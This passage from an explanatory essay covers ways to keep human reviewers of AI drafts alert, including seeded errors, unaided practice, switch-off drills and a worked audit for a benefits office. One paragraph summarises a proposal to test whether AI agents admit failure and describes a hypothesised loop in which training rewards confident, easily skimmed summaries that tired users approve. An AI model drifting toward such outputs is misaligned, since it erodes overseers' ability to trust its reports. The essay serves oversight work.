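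Paying reviewers for the errors they find avoids this cost, but a reviewer might go weeks without a bonus through no fault of their own, and the office has to confirm that each reported error is real. Few offices pay reviewers this way, but the same reasoning applies to praise, promotion and the fear of dismissal. If a manager hears about a missed error only once a year, staff have little reason to look for errors every day.

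Wharton's summary says that managers might reasonably respond by delaying better AI, accepting its occasional failures or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It also suggests a more attractive option, AI with predictable weaknesses. Suppose the AI gets 50 of 10,000 cases wrong, and all 50 are among the 1,000 cases involving self-employed applicants. The error rate in that group is 5%, so a bonus of €20 is enough again, and the reviewers can skip the other 9,000 cases.

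*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in an experiment that people checking facts put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. This is a good argument against making people check everything, as long as the AI's confidence remains a reliable guide to its accuracy. It did not when the benefits office changed models.

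The formula also leaves out pride in the job, which may matter more than bonuses. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for points the AI was likely to have awarded wrongly, or making sure borderline answers were graded fairly. These were small groups doing an unfamiliar task in a hurry, but their reaction suggests that having to check everything can make people less willing to check, as well as less attentive.

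### Seeded errors

Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, and this has little to do with pay. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same mammograms in a batch where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. An audit that gives staff a batch of cases that are obviously a test can therefore make them look much better than they are on an ordinary day.

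Airports routinely use seeded errors. Software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. When screeners spot one, they press a button, and a message explains that it was a test. This gives the airport a running catch rate and shows screeners many more threats than passengers bring.

Planting errors would also help with the incentive problem. If the benefits office plants errors in 4.5% of cases and the AI makes errors in another 0.5%, reviewers will find something wrong in about one case in 20. The bonus they need falls from €200 back to €20, and the office already knows the correct answer in most of the cases for which it pays a bonus.

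Checking 200 seeded drafts at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, and somebody also has to write them. The office needs a reliable way to remove the seeds that reviewers miss, or it will send real people wrong decisions. The seeds also have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, because reviewers who learn to spot planted errors by their odd formatting will score well without getting better at catching real ones.

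Seeded errors may also test only one part of a check. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators got fake weapons and explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches, while the projected images test only how well a screener reads an X-ray.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend using missed seeds to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, a signal that is easier to collect. Reviewers could be skimming, or they could have become faster. The paper warns that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse it to judge performance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully. To limit these risks,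 the benefits office could report results for teams rather than individuals.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that its answer doesn't influence them. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), some people had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing its advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

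Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can also make people too stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. An organisation that uses this approach might therefore reduce errors from over-reliance but add errors from under-reliance, so it should measure both.

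The main obstacle is time. If a caseworker needs 40 minutes to handle a case from scratch but ten to check a draft, fully judging every case first would remove nearly all the benefit of using AI. A quicker option would be to read the payslip and write down a rough payment, perhaps to the nearest €50, before opening the draft. This takes a minute or two and would expose large errors, but not a mistake of €10.

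### Practice without the AI

The World Economic Forum article recommends that institutions require regular practice without AI, as they do for pilots, rather than leave it to individuals to keep their skills from fading. It is hard to decide how much practice is enough.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a model. The share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill steady is:

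**h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)**

Here π is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, φ is how fast people learn from those cases, and γ is how fast they lose skill when the machine does the work. The required share rises as the AI improves. If people learn 20 times as fast as they forget, they would have to work on half of all cases themselves when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and 91% when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. The paper reaches a similar figure for radiology, where doctors would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from the machine, leaving little reason to use the AI.

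This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper also considers the case where checking a correct answer teaches them something. If it teaches a tenth as much as a failure does, the shares in the example fall to about 26% and 32%, and they still rise as the AI improves, but much less steeply. Someone who works out a payment unaided presumably learns from it even when the AI would have got it right. Without measurements of how fast people learn and forget in a particular job, the model can't be used to set a schedule.

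A modest schedule would add little time. If caseworkers did one case in 20 from scratch, their average time per case would rise from 10 minutes to 11.5. The AI could draft the same cases in the background, so the office could compare the AI's error rate with the caseworkers'. Evidence that such practice works is limited but encouraging. In the Swedish trial, radiologists' unaided detection held steady, but they read without AI in about half of their sessions, far more practice than one case in 20.

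Practice also has to include difficult cases. A caseworker who handles one simple application by hand each day will get better at simple applications, which are probably the ones the AI gets right.

### Rotation and breaks

Moving people between tasks mainly helps them stay attentive. Airports commonly take screeners off the X-ray machine after about 20 minutes, within Bainbridge's half-hour limit. An office can similarly alternate an hour of checking drafts with an hour of phone calls.

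Rotation requires training more people in each task, and a reviewer who moves on may lose track of a complicated case. It also does little to maintain skill unless some of the other tasks involve working without AI, because a rested reviewer who no longer knows the rules will still miss a wrong payment.

### Protected work for newcomers

Practice schedules assume that staff already have the skill, but newcomers still have to learn it. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, point out that the tasks easiest to give to AI are often those that teach juniors to judge its output, because they are numerous, follow a set procedure and are easy to check. In their example of an AI that conducts survey interviews, researchers would design the interviews and code the first answers themselves, partly to avoid being swayed by the AI and partly so that juniors learn how to do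 this work.

A benefits office could have each new caseworker handle their first 300 cases without AI. At 30 extra minutes per case, this would add about 150 hours, or four working weeks. That is manageable, but a rival office could skip the training and hire the caseworker once they had completed it.

The evidence doesn't show that newcomers have to avoid AI altogether. The programmers in Anthropic's experiment learned less with an AI assistant, but the few Polish doctors who had trained with AI did well without it. Trainees could work through a case first and then compare their answer with the AI's draft. This would give them quick feedback that a busy supervisor might not have time for. The office would still need to test trainees without AI before letting them approve drafts.

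### Drills with the AI switched off

A drill could have shown AccComp how much its accountants depended on their software while they could still fall back on it. Netflix does something similar with Chaos Monkey, a program it wrote to shut down servers at random during working hours, so that engineers are at their desks when they discover weaknesses.

The benefits office might switch off the AI for one team for a day, without warning. If the team normally checks 200 drafts a day, it would complete about 50 cases from scratch and leave a backlog of 150. With the AI back on, clearing the backlog would take about three-quarters of a day's work. The office would learn how many cases the team can handle without the AI, how many it gets wrong and whether anyone can find the old instructions.

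A one-day drill cannot show whether staff could keep going for a month. It can also be too reassuring if other teams are still using the AI and can help, because a real failure might affect every team at once and disable the records system too. The drill should avoid urgent cases so that nobody loses their rent money because of a test.

### Proposals from 2026

Mitchell and colleagues include most of these methods in their inventory for overseeing AI agents. Two other proposals from 2026 focus on the organisation around the reviewer.

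| Proposal | Main concern | What it offers | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Keeping the overseer alert and skilled | A list of methods for developers and employers | No new experiments; others have tested some of the methods |
| Wu and colleagues | How a workflow affects people over time | Six conditions and a standard record of each workflow | Proposes a pilot |
| Gaube and colleagues | Who oversees what, and at which level | A definition, a structure and a template | Filled in for examples from several fields |

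Wu and colleagues would give AI more freedom when people can easily inspect its output, reverse its mistakes and limit the damage. Their definition of meaningful human control includes being able to keep working when the system is unavailable, which goes further than Article 14's stop button. The workflow record they propose would include time spent on checking and repairs. In Singapore, 70.7% of firms that had adopted AI reported higher productivity, but Wu and colleagues point out that the statistics don't capture all the work of checking and fixing its output.

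*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and divides it into at least three layers. At the benefits office, a caseworker would correct individual drafts, an analyst would look for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer would enforce the law and the supplier's contract. This division is useful because a caseworker can't tell from a single draft that the AI has started getting one kind of case wrong more often.

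Mitchell and colleagues pay more attention to the AI itself. They suggest testing whether agents admit failure by giving them impossible tasks, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The risk is plausible, but they have not shown it happening. Two of their proposed measures are new and come without test results. One tracks whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks changes in an agent's style as its user gets tired.

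An organisation could combine the three proposals, using Gaube and colleagues' template to assign the work, Wu and colleagues' record to track the burden it creates, and Mitchell and colleagues' methods to keep people alert. None of the proposals shows how much better the combination would work than a simpler arrangement. An organisation with a small budget should probably start with seeded errors, because the results would show whether the other methods were helping.

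### An example audit

Suppose the benefits office plants 200 errors among three months of ordinary drafts, and its caseworkers find 150. The catch rate is 75%. The usual formula for the margin of error gives:

**1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06**

The true rate is therefore probably between 69% and 81%. The margin would be somewhat wider if a few careless reviewers accounted for most of the misses. For a caseworker who saw 20 of the seeds, the margin would be about 19 points, which is far too wide to judge an individual.

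The result makes the office's ordinary records more useful. If caseworkers also corrected 40 real errors in those three months, the AI probably made about 53, and about 13 got through. This assumes that the real errors were as easy to catch as the planted ones, so it helps to break the result down by type:

| Type of error | Planted | Found | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 80 | 76 | 95% |
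| Misread payslip | 80 | 62 | 78% |
| Out-of-date rule | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| **Total** | **200** | **150** | **75%** |

The average hides a serious weakness. If half of the AI's real errors come from out-of-date rules, 40% from misread payslips and 10% from arithmetic, caseworkers catch only about 56% of them.

The office should repeat the audit every three months with new seeded errors of the same types and difficulty. It should spread them across the period, because planting many in one week would make errors more common and temporarily improve caseworkers' ability to find them. It should compare each result with both the first and the previous one. Two audits of this size must differ by about nine points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so a decline of three points per audit would be hard to distinguish from chance for most of a year.

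An audit like this can't cover mistakes that nobody has thought to plant. The office also needs to count the correct drafts that caseworkers wrongly change, since a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. It would still need a drill with the AI switched off to find out whether staff can manage without it.

The office should decide in advance what result would make it stop relying more heavily on the AI. One way is to plan for a bad period. If the AI's error rate could return to 5%, 10,000 cases would contain 500 errors. If the office decides it could cope with at most 175 of them getting through, it needs a catch rate of at least 65%.

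| Audit | Found out of 200 | Likely range | Errors getting through in a bad period | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 69–81% | 125 | Continue |
| 2 | 144 | 66–78% | 140 | Continue |
| 3 | 138 | 63–75% | 155 | Stop expanding |
| 4 | 110 | 48–62% | 225 | Cut back |

The third result is above 65%, but the true catch rate may not be. With 200 seeds, this happens when caseworkers find 142 or fewer. After this result, the office should not cut staff, drop checks or give the AI new kinds of cases until a larger audit shows that the catch rate is high enough. After the fourth result, the office should restore second checks or take some cases away from the AI while it retrains people.

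The minimum should also apply to each serious type of error. The first audit passed overall, but caseworkers found only 12 of the 40 out-of-date rules, so the office should already have stopped relying on caseworkers to notice when the AI applies an old rule. Until they improve, someone who knows the new rules could work through every affected case by hand whenever the law changes.
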